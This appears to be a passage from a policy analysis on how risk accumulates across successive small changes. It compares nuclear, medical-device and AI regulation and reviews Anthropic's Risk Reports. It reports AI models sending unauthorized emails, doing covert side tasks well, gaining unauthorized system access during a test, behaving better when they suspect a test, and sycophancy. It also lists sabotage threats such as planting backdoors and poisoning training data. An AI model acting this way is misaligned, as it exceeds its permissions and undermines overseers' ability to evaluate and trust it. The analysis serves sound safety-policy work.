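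The limits in the left-hand column apply to each proposal separately. Suppose a plant's total is 2 in 100,000, and its operator keeps proposing changes that each add 9 in 10,000,000. After 89 of these changes, the total would reach 1 in 10,000, and the operator would not have had to calculate it for any of them. As a soft safeguard, the guide says the operator should look for ways to reduce the total if there are signs that it is considerably above 1 in 10,000.

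For larger changes, the total does act as a cap. If each change added 9 in 1,000,000, nine of them would take the same plant just past 1 in 10,000, and the NRC would not normally consider a tenth. The cap applies to the plant's total risk, whatever its starting point, so a plant that starts with a low risk can add more risk than one that starts near the cap. All the boundaries are approximate, and the NRC can use its judgment near them.

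The guide also explains how operators should track earlier changes. Ideally, the risk model already includes them all. If not, the operator should list the calculated increase in risk, the equipment affected and any compensating measures for each change it has submitted to the NRC but not yet added to the model. As a plant approaches the limits, the operator should also discuss the combined effect of past changes and the trend in risk. The operator can include past changes that made the plant safer, so that the record shows the net change as well as the increases.

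Updating the whole model is better than adding up separate estimates, because changes interact. Suppose a plant has two backup pumps that fail independently, each 1% of the time, so both fail together once in 10,000 attempts. One change doubles the first pump's failure rate, and another doubles the second's. Compared with the original plant, each change alone adds 1 in 10,000 to the chance that both fail. Together they add 3 in 10,000, because the new chance is 2% of 2%, or 4 in 10,000. Adding the two separate estimates gives an increase of only 2 in 10,000, which is a third too low.

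AI developers have no comparable model. Nobody can yet credibly estimate how much a new round of training changes the yearly chance of a disaster, so a cap on total AI change has to use stand-ins such as test scores or compute. The nuclear figures are imperfect too. The NRC acknowledges that risk models cannot explicitly capture the effect of an organization's performance, which may also matter a great deal at an AI company.

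### Repeated "minimal" changes

Under 10 CFR 50.59, operators can make many smaller changes without asking the NRC. Before 1999, a strict reading of the regulation required NRC review of any increase in the probability of an accident. The final rule in the Federal Register (1999) relaxed this. An operator now needs approval only if a change would cause "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of accidents, the likelihood of equipment failures or the resulting radiation doses, or if it fails one of several other tests.

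The rule compares each change with the current plant, including earlier changes, not the plant the NRC originally licensed. The reference therefore moves with every change, much as it does when a developer compares each model with its predecessor. The rule treats repeated minimal increases differently depending on the kind of risk.

For radiation doses, each change can use up at most 10% of the margin left before the legal limit, so the allowed increase shrinks as the dose approaches the limit. Suppose an accident would give a person at the edge of the site a thyroid dose of 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose), and the limit is 300 rem. The margin is 275 rem, so one change can add at most 27.5 rem. If it adds that much, the next can add at most 24.75 rem. After ten changes of the largest permitted size, the dose would be about 204 rem. Further changes could bring it closer to 300 rem, but it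 would never reach the limit. For some accidents, NRC guidelines set a lower ceiling, such as 75 rem for an accident while handling fuel.

So repeated changes cannot exceed the limit, but they can use up most of the margin, and an operator can avoid review by splitting a change. In one of the NRC's examples, a change raises the dose in a fuel-handling accident from 25 to 65 rem. It needs approval because it adds 40 rem, and the most it could add without approval is 27.5. Two separate changes of 20 rem each would need no approval and would also bring the dose to 65 rem.

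The moving reference can also be too strict. Suppose an operator cuts a dose from 100 to 60 rem and later makes a change that raises it to 95. The second change adds 35 rem when only 24 is allowed, so it needs approval even though the dose is still lower than the original 100. Some commenters raised this kind of case before the NRC adopted the rule. A limit on net change since the last NRC review would have allowed the second change without approval.

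Accident frequencies have weaker protection. According to guidance quoted by the Nuclear Energy Institute (2020), an industry group, an increase of more than 10% in an accident's frequency can count as more than minimal. For the failure of a component, the limit is a factor of two. If each change raised an accident's frequency by 10% of its current value, eight changes would more than double it. The accident must stay in its original category, such as accidents not expected during the life of the plant, but these categories are broad.

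NRC rules generally prevent an operator from switching to a more favorable method of calculating doses and then using the new result to show that an increase is minimal. A change of method needs its own review unless it meets set conditions. AI developers can guard against the same problem by rerunning the baseline whenever they change a test.

Both parts of this arrangement may soon change. In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting operators use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase is minimal (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). In 1999 it had refused to let them use the figures in Regulatory Guide 1.174 this way, partly because it had written those figures for changes that its staff would review. The proposal would also let operators make some changes of method without review if they have an approved program for checking their methods. The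 proposal was apparently still pending in late October, when a different rule became the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the executive order behind the overhaul (gHale, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, 2026).

Numerical estimates could make accumulation easier to see if operators had to report the running total. If each operator only had to show that its latest increase was small, the estimates would add precision without limiting the total.

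### Laws that look at one modification at a time

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also uses the phrase "substantially modified."

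SB 53 does not define "substantially modified" or name the version with which a developer should compare an update. It leaves large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide. A developer could therefore compare each update with the previous version, find that none is substantial, and release ten in a row without a new report. If it instead compared each update with the last version that had a report, the law would limit the total change allowed before a new report was due. The state could require this comparison without setting a numerical threshold.

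Elsewhere in the same law, California does count cumulatively. It defines a "frontier" model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for the original training and for any later fine-tuning or other significant modifications by the developer. A developer therefore cannot keep a model below the threshold by splitting its training into many small rounds.

According to the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties under the AI Act for that modification if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Three companies could modify a model in turn, each using 30% of the computing power that had gone into the version it received.

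| Modification | Share of the received model's compute | Total compute, with the first model as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 1.30 |
| Second | 30% | 1.69 |
| Third | 30% | 2.20 |

If "the original model" means the one each company received, no company exceeds the threshold, although together they have added more computing power than the first developer used. If it means the first model in the series, the second company exceeds the threshold, because the compute it added equals 39% of that model's. Counting every modification since the first model would be even stricter, but the second company might have no way of knowing what the first company did.

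Most modifications use far less than a third of the original compute, so accumulation is probably a smaller problem here than the choice of compute as the measure. A company can change how a model behaves with a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it.

### Objections to a cap

Compute is a poor stand-in for risk for the same reason. Even effective compute, which reflects test performance, was designed to track capabilities during the main training run. It does not measure whether a model has become less honest or more willing to exceed its permissions. Anthropic added its six-month limit because it had no good way to measure the effects of fine-tuning and better tools, and it described both measurement problems as open research questions.

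Compute still has some advantages as a measure of change. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, the raw figure has little noise, and a model cannot lower it by recognizing a test. A sensible policy would set separate caps on compute, changes in dangerous capabilities and changes in safe behavior, and require a full assessment when any cap is reached. More caps mean more false alarms, though, so the developer would have to widen the limits on noisy test scores or use larger tests.

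Another objection is that a small change sometimes has a large effect. The GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT sycophantic would almost certainly not have reached a fourfold compute trigger or exceeded a cap based on the test scores OpenAI had at the time. This is a strong argument against using a cap to exempt releases from testing, as Anthropic's policy did for models below its trigger, but a much weaker one against using a cap in addition to testing every release.

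Splitting is less of a problem for a cumulative cap than for rules about single changes. The two dose increases of 20 rem still add up to 40, even if the operator calls them separate changes. But the developer has to record every change, including those too small to announce. If it leaves out changes of less than one point, a model's score can fall by more than ten points in steps of 0.9 while the reported total stays at zero.

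A developer might give an updated model a new name and restart the count of total change, or keep the old name to suggest that little has changed. The count should therefore run from the last fully assessed model to the one users now receive, regardless of their names or whether they share any weights, and only a full assessment should reset it.

A harder problem is that the developer usually measures the change itself. Anthropic's worry about its old thresholds also applies to caps, since a company that must run an expensive assessment at a fourfold increase has a reason to conclude that the increase is 3.9-fold. Honest evaluators could easily differ by that much while the measure is still experimental. An outside reviewer could check the figure, or the developer could treat anything close to the limit as having reached it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy included a form of the second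 approach. If an assessed model was just below a dangerous capability threshold, the company could allow less than the usual fourfold increase before stronger safeguards were in place. This resembles the NRC's shrinking dose allowance, except that Anthropic could choose whether to apply it.

Only changes in the model can trigger a cap on total change, so a lineage that stays well within every limit may go years without a full assessment, even as its baseline goes out of date. Anthropic's six-month limit dealt with part of this problem because it applied even if measured capabilities had hardly changed.

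## Repeating the full assessment on a schedule

A developer can deal with an aging baseline by repeating the full assessment at fixed intervals, even if its models seem to have barely changed. The newly assessed model then becomes the baseline for later comparisons, a step known as rebaselining. Those comparisons no longer include any drift that was accepted in the new assessment.

### What a new assessment needs

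The earlier lineage starts by handling 95% of harmful prompts safely and loses one point with each version. Suppose its developer lets no version fall more than five points below the baseline and reassesses every fourth version. If the developer records the current score as the new baseline at each reassessment, the limit never blocks a release.

| Assessment | Baseline score | Lowest score allowed before the next assessment | At or above a fixed floor of 90%? |
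|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 90% | Yes |
| Second | 91% | 86% | Yes |
| Third | 87% | 82% | No |
| Fourth | 83% | 78% | No |

By the fourth assessment, the rate of unsafe answers has risen from 5% to 17% without any version breaking the rule. A developer that required at least 90% safe answers would have had to stop by the third assessment. A new assessment therefore needs criteria for acceptable risk that do not depend on any earlier model. A minimum score on one test is the simplest such criterion, but it loses its meaning when the test changes. A criterion based on harm, such as whether a novice could make a known weapon with the model's help, stays useful for longer.

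Evaluators also have to reassess how the model could cause harm, because it may have new tools and new kinds of users. They need to test it with current attacks and check that its safeguards are running.

Evaluators don't have to discard everything from the last assessment. A study of how hard it is to grow a certain pathogen may still be valid a year later, because it is about the pathogen, not the model. A finding that version 3 did not deceive users, however, is only evidence about version 3. Evaluators who want to apply it to version 9 have to explain why it carries over, and they can't do that just by pointing out that version 8 passed.

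Sometimes a developer has a good reason to accept a lower score, such as a new filter outside the model that blocks most of the bad answers. Whoever approves the new baseline should then see the total change since the first assessment and accept it openly.

### Schedules in force

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, regardless of when it releases models. Each report covers all models publicly available on a chosen date, up to 30 days before publication, and any internal models that Anthropic considers significantly riskier than those in earlier reports. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by citing the risks from other companies' models.

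Separating reports from releases allows the reports to cover models that are never released. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2. Staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, but the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic publishes system cards when it releases models, so Model 2 might never have had one.

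The EU's Code of Practice also has a six-month schedule. For their most capable models on the market, signatories must send the AI Office an updated Model Report, the Code's name for a report on a model's risks, at least every six months. They can skip the update in three cases:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools and other resources have not changed since the last report.
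- They will put a more capable model on the market within a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

The first exception lets the assessment of an unchanged model grow old, although signatories must still update the report if they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold. The second does little harm, because the new model needs its own full assessment before release. The third matters most for drift, because it lets a developer use a comparison to avoid the scheduled assessment that could show whether earlier comparisons had missed something.

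An Illinois law, SB 315, will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. How much these audits help with drift will depend on what the auditors examine. Anthropic's policy already provides for a roughly annual outside review, but it checks only whether the company followed its own procedures, not the results. A developer whose procedures require comparing each model only with its predecessor could follow them and pass such a review every year.

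### New and inherited evidence in the February report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) was the first under this policy. It covers sabotage by AI models, automated research, and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons risk. Most of the analysis is about Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. Focusing on the most capable model is a sensible shortcut for assessing dangerous capabilities, since a weaker model can usually do less damage, but it works less well for assessing behavior, because a weaker model can still be less honest.

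Much of the sabotage section was new work. Anthropic put Opus 4.6 through simulated scenarios, studied its internal workings, monitored early use, and had outsiders test it. Anthropic found that in rare cases the model sent unauthorized emails to finish a task. When researchers told it to carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed, it did so significantly better than earlier models. Anthropic called this concerning but did not think it undermined the overall conclusion.

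Other parts of the case relied on earlier models. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have dangerous goals partly because it was "sufficiently similar" to Opus 4.5, which many people had used without any serious warning signs emerging. This is close to the reasoning behind a 510(k) clearance. Anthropic acknowledged that the argument could not show in advance that all its future models would be safe, and that it worked only if the earlier model was similar in training and not dramatically less capable. It also presented several other arguments and considered none of them sufficient alone.

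Anthropic applied the conclusion of its 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to future models within a stated scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR evaluates AI models and the risks they pose.

Anthropic also used Opus 4.5 to help assess its successor, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 and older models ran or graded some of the tests, and Opus 4.5 checked employees' coding sessions for misbehavior by the AI. It also rated each training environment for incentives to seek power, on a scale of 0 to 100, and no rating exceeded 18. Anthropic trusted the graders mainly because staff had spent dozens of hours reviewing their output, and partly because Opus 4.5 had a good record in use. If Opus 4.5 had a blind spot that Opus 4.6 shared, these checks could have missed it.

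The section on automated research was much weaker. METR (2026) judged that its evidence did not support the conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had used a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and its summary of the results counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. The section alone would therefore not have justified making Opus 4.6 a baseline.

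The argument from experience also assumes that the developer would notice warning signs. In January 2026, a month before the report, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to another organization's system during a cybersecurity test. Its instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates the discovery to August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the four incidents it already knew about and nothing else as severe. The model may have believed the simulation story, so the incident is weak evidence of dangerous goals. But it is good evidence that the absence of reported incidents in February did not mean none had occurred.

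### What changed in August

The next edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, raised the rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In the system card for its next models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents. In June, Anthropic (2026) had corrected a summary of the risk from Mythos 5 from "low" to "very low" to match the rest of that model's system card.

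Comparing Mythos 5 with its predecessor would not have led to the August revision, because the unfavorable findings also applied to earlier models. If evaluators learn that they have been too confident about a whole lineage, each model in it can still look as safe as the one before, so they have to reassess the absolute level of risk.

The August report also disclosed that Anthropic's filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not covered the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. Tests of the models alone would not have found this gap. It lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, during which about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had listed these filters among its protections in February, while the gap was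 still open.

The August report still inherited some of its reasoning, claiming that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes hidden, pervasive misalignment unlikely in the current ones. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, also has a section on experience with prior models. So Anthropic used the record of older models in assessing Opus 4.6 in February, Mythos Preview in April, and Mythos 5 and Model 2 in August. This resembles a predicate chain, although Anthropic also ran new tests at each link. The weakest link is probably from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, because the argument needs a predecessor that is not much less capable, and this jump in capability was unusually large.

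The list of threats also changed little. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the eight ways a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe were familiar. They include planting backdoors in code and poisoning the training data of later models. He objects that the list covers deliberate harm, whereas recent failures at OpenAI mostly involved incidental damage by models pursuing something else. He also doubts that ruling out eight known dangers is much evidence against unforeseen ones. A reassessment that starts from the previous list can miss whatever that list left out, even if evaluators study every item again.

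Anthropic had also changed two of its risk thresholds since February, and it disclosed both changes in the report. The threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons now depends on whether a model could replace the scarce experts such a project needs. A July revision clarified that the automated research threshold is not met if AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI's help. Both changes may be improvements, but a developer that rewrites a threshold as its models approach it can make drift permanent, just as it can by moving the baseline. The developer could guard against this by assessing its current models under both the old and new wording and publishing both results.

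The exact position of a threshold was still in question in August. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agree that the catastrophic risk was low, but think the models may already have crossed the early warning threshold.

### How much can change between assessments

METR reported in November 2026 that the time horizon of AI models was doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. If the doubling continues at that pace, the time horizon will grow by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) in t months.

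| Time since the last assessment | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8-fold |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold |
| 7 months | 3.8-fold |
| 12 months | Tenfold |

The seven-month row accounts for Anthropic's 30-day allowance. If the company waits the full six months between reports, one report's information about its models can be seven months old when the next appears. The August report, which covers models as of July 15, used the whole allowance.

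A developer can also choose how much growth to allow between assessments and use the formula to calculate the interval. Reassessing each time the time horizon doubles would require a report every 3.6 months, and allowing no more than 50% growth would require one about every two months. A longer time horizon does not translate directly into more risk, since METR's tasks are largely about software. But an annual assessment on its own looks far too infrequent for capabilities that grow at anything like this rate.

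Anthropic's releases are another measure of the gap. Fable and Mythos models with the same number share an underlying model, so each pair counts once. Anthropic introduced at least two new models between the February report and July 15, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. It has released at least four more since then: Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. Nusca (2026) reported the 5.1 upgrade at the start of September, less than three weeks after the August report. Anthropic publishes system cards with its releases, so these models were tested, but the next Risk Report is not due until mid-February 2027.

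The count may not rise much before then. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models on November 30 so that safety and security work could keep up. Such a pause stops drift among publicly released models while it lasts, but staff can still use newer models internally.

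### Clearances that last and certificates that expire

A 510(k) clearance doesn't expire, so a manufacturer can sell a device for decades on the basis of one comparison, as long as it makes no change big enough to require another. Some manufacturers file what the industry calls a "catch-up" 510(k), which covers a series of smaller changes they had recorded only in their own files. This lets FDA consider the changes together, but the agency still compares the device with a predicate, so a catch-up submission updates the chain of comparisons without providing a full assessment.

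The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation requires most devices above the lowest risk class to have a certificate from a notified body, a private organization that a government has approved to assess devices. A certificate lasts at most five years, and the notified body can extend it only after reassessing the device. Five years would be much too long for AI. At METR's current doubling time, the time horizon would grow about 100,000-fold in five years, though that figure is mainly a reason not to plan that far ahead on this trend.

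Renewal needs enough qualified assessors. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers until as late as the end of 2028 to move older devices to the new rules, largely because notified bodies could not handle the work in time. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the five-year limit with periodic reviews. There are far fewer AI products to assess, but few organizations can assess them, and the products change much faster.

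### Missed deadlines and slow reviews

In 2024, when Anthropic extended its testing interval from three months to six, it admitted that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late and said the extra time had improved them. At today's doubling time, the time horizon grows about 2% in three days and 78% in three months, so the extension was far larger than the delay that prompted it. The concern about quality was still reasonable. Anthropic also admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic ways of getting the best from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or make several attempts. Such gaps do more damage in a full assessment than in a routine check because every later comparison relies on the full assessment.

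Outside review also takes time. The August report is 186 pages long, and METR's reviews of two sections came out 67 and 83 days after the report. If Anthropic had been publishing every three months, its next report would have been due nine days after the second review, leaving almost no time to act on the criticism. Anthropic asks formal reviewers to comment within 30 days, but its policy requires formal review only in limited circumstances, such as when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research.

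A quick review can also be shallow. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work for METR as relatively lightweight. They relied only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing. For METR's later review of automated research, Anthropic provided extensive private data.

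More frequent assessments also do little to correct for models that recognize when they are being tested. In February, Anthropic found that this awareness moderately affected Opus 4.6's behavior, and it listed the problem among the limitations of its August report. If a model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, testing it more often will repeat the same error. Evaluators need other kinds of evidence, such as records of ordinary use and studies of the model's internal workings.

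### Fixed dates and events

A developer could instead reassess after a jump in capability, a serious incident or a new use. This can be much quicker than waiting for a scheduled date. Anthropic published its analysis of Mythos Preview on April 7, about six weeks after the February report. If it had waited for the next scheduled report, the analysis would have come four months later.

Event triggers work only if somebody notices the event and admits that it counts. The gap in the weapons filters, for example, lasted eleven months. Anthropic found the January incident while gathering transcripts to share with METR, not through a scheduled assessment. But fixed dates prevent a developer from avoiding an assessment by deciding that nothing important has changed. The strongest arrangement would use both, with a reassessment after any major event and a deadline for the next one even if no such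 event occurs.

The developer also needs a rule for what to do if it misses the scheduled date. Extending the deadline lets drift continue, and enforcing it strictly encourages hurried tests. The developer could instead hold back new models until the assessment is finished, which would give evaluators the time they need without adding to the number of versions since the last full assessment.
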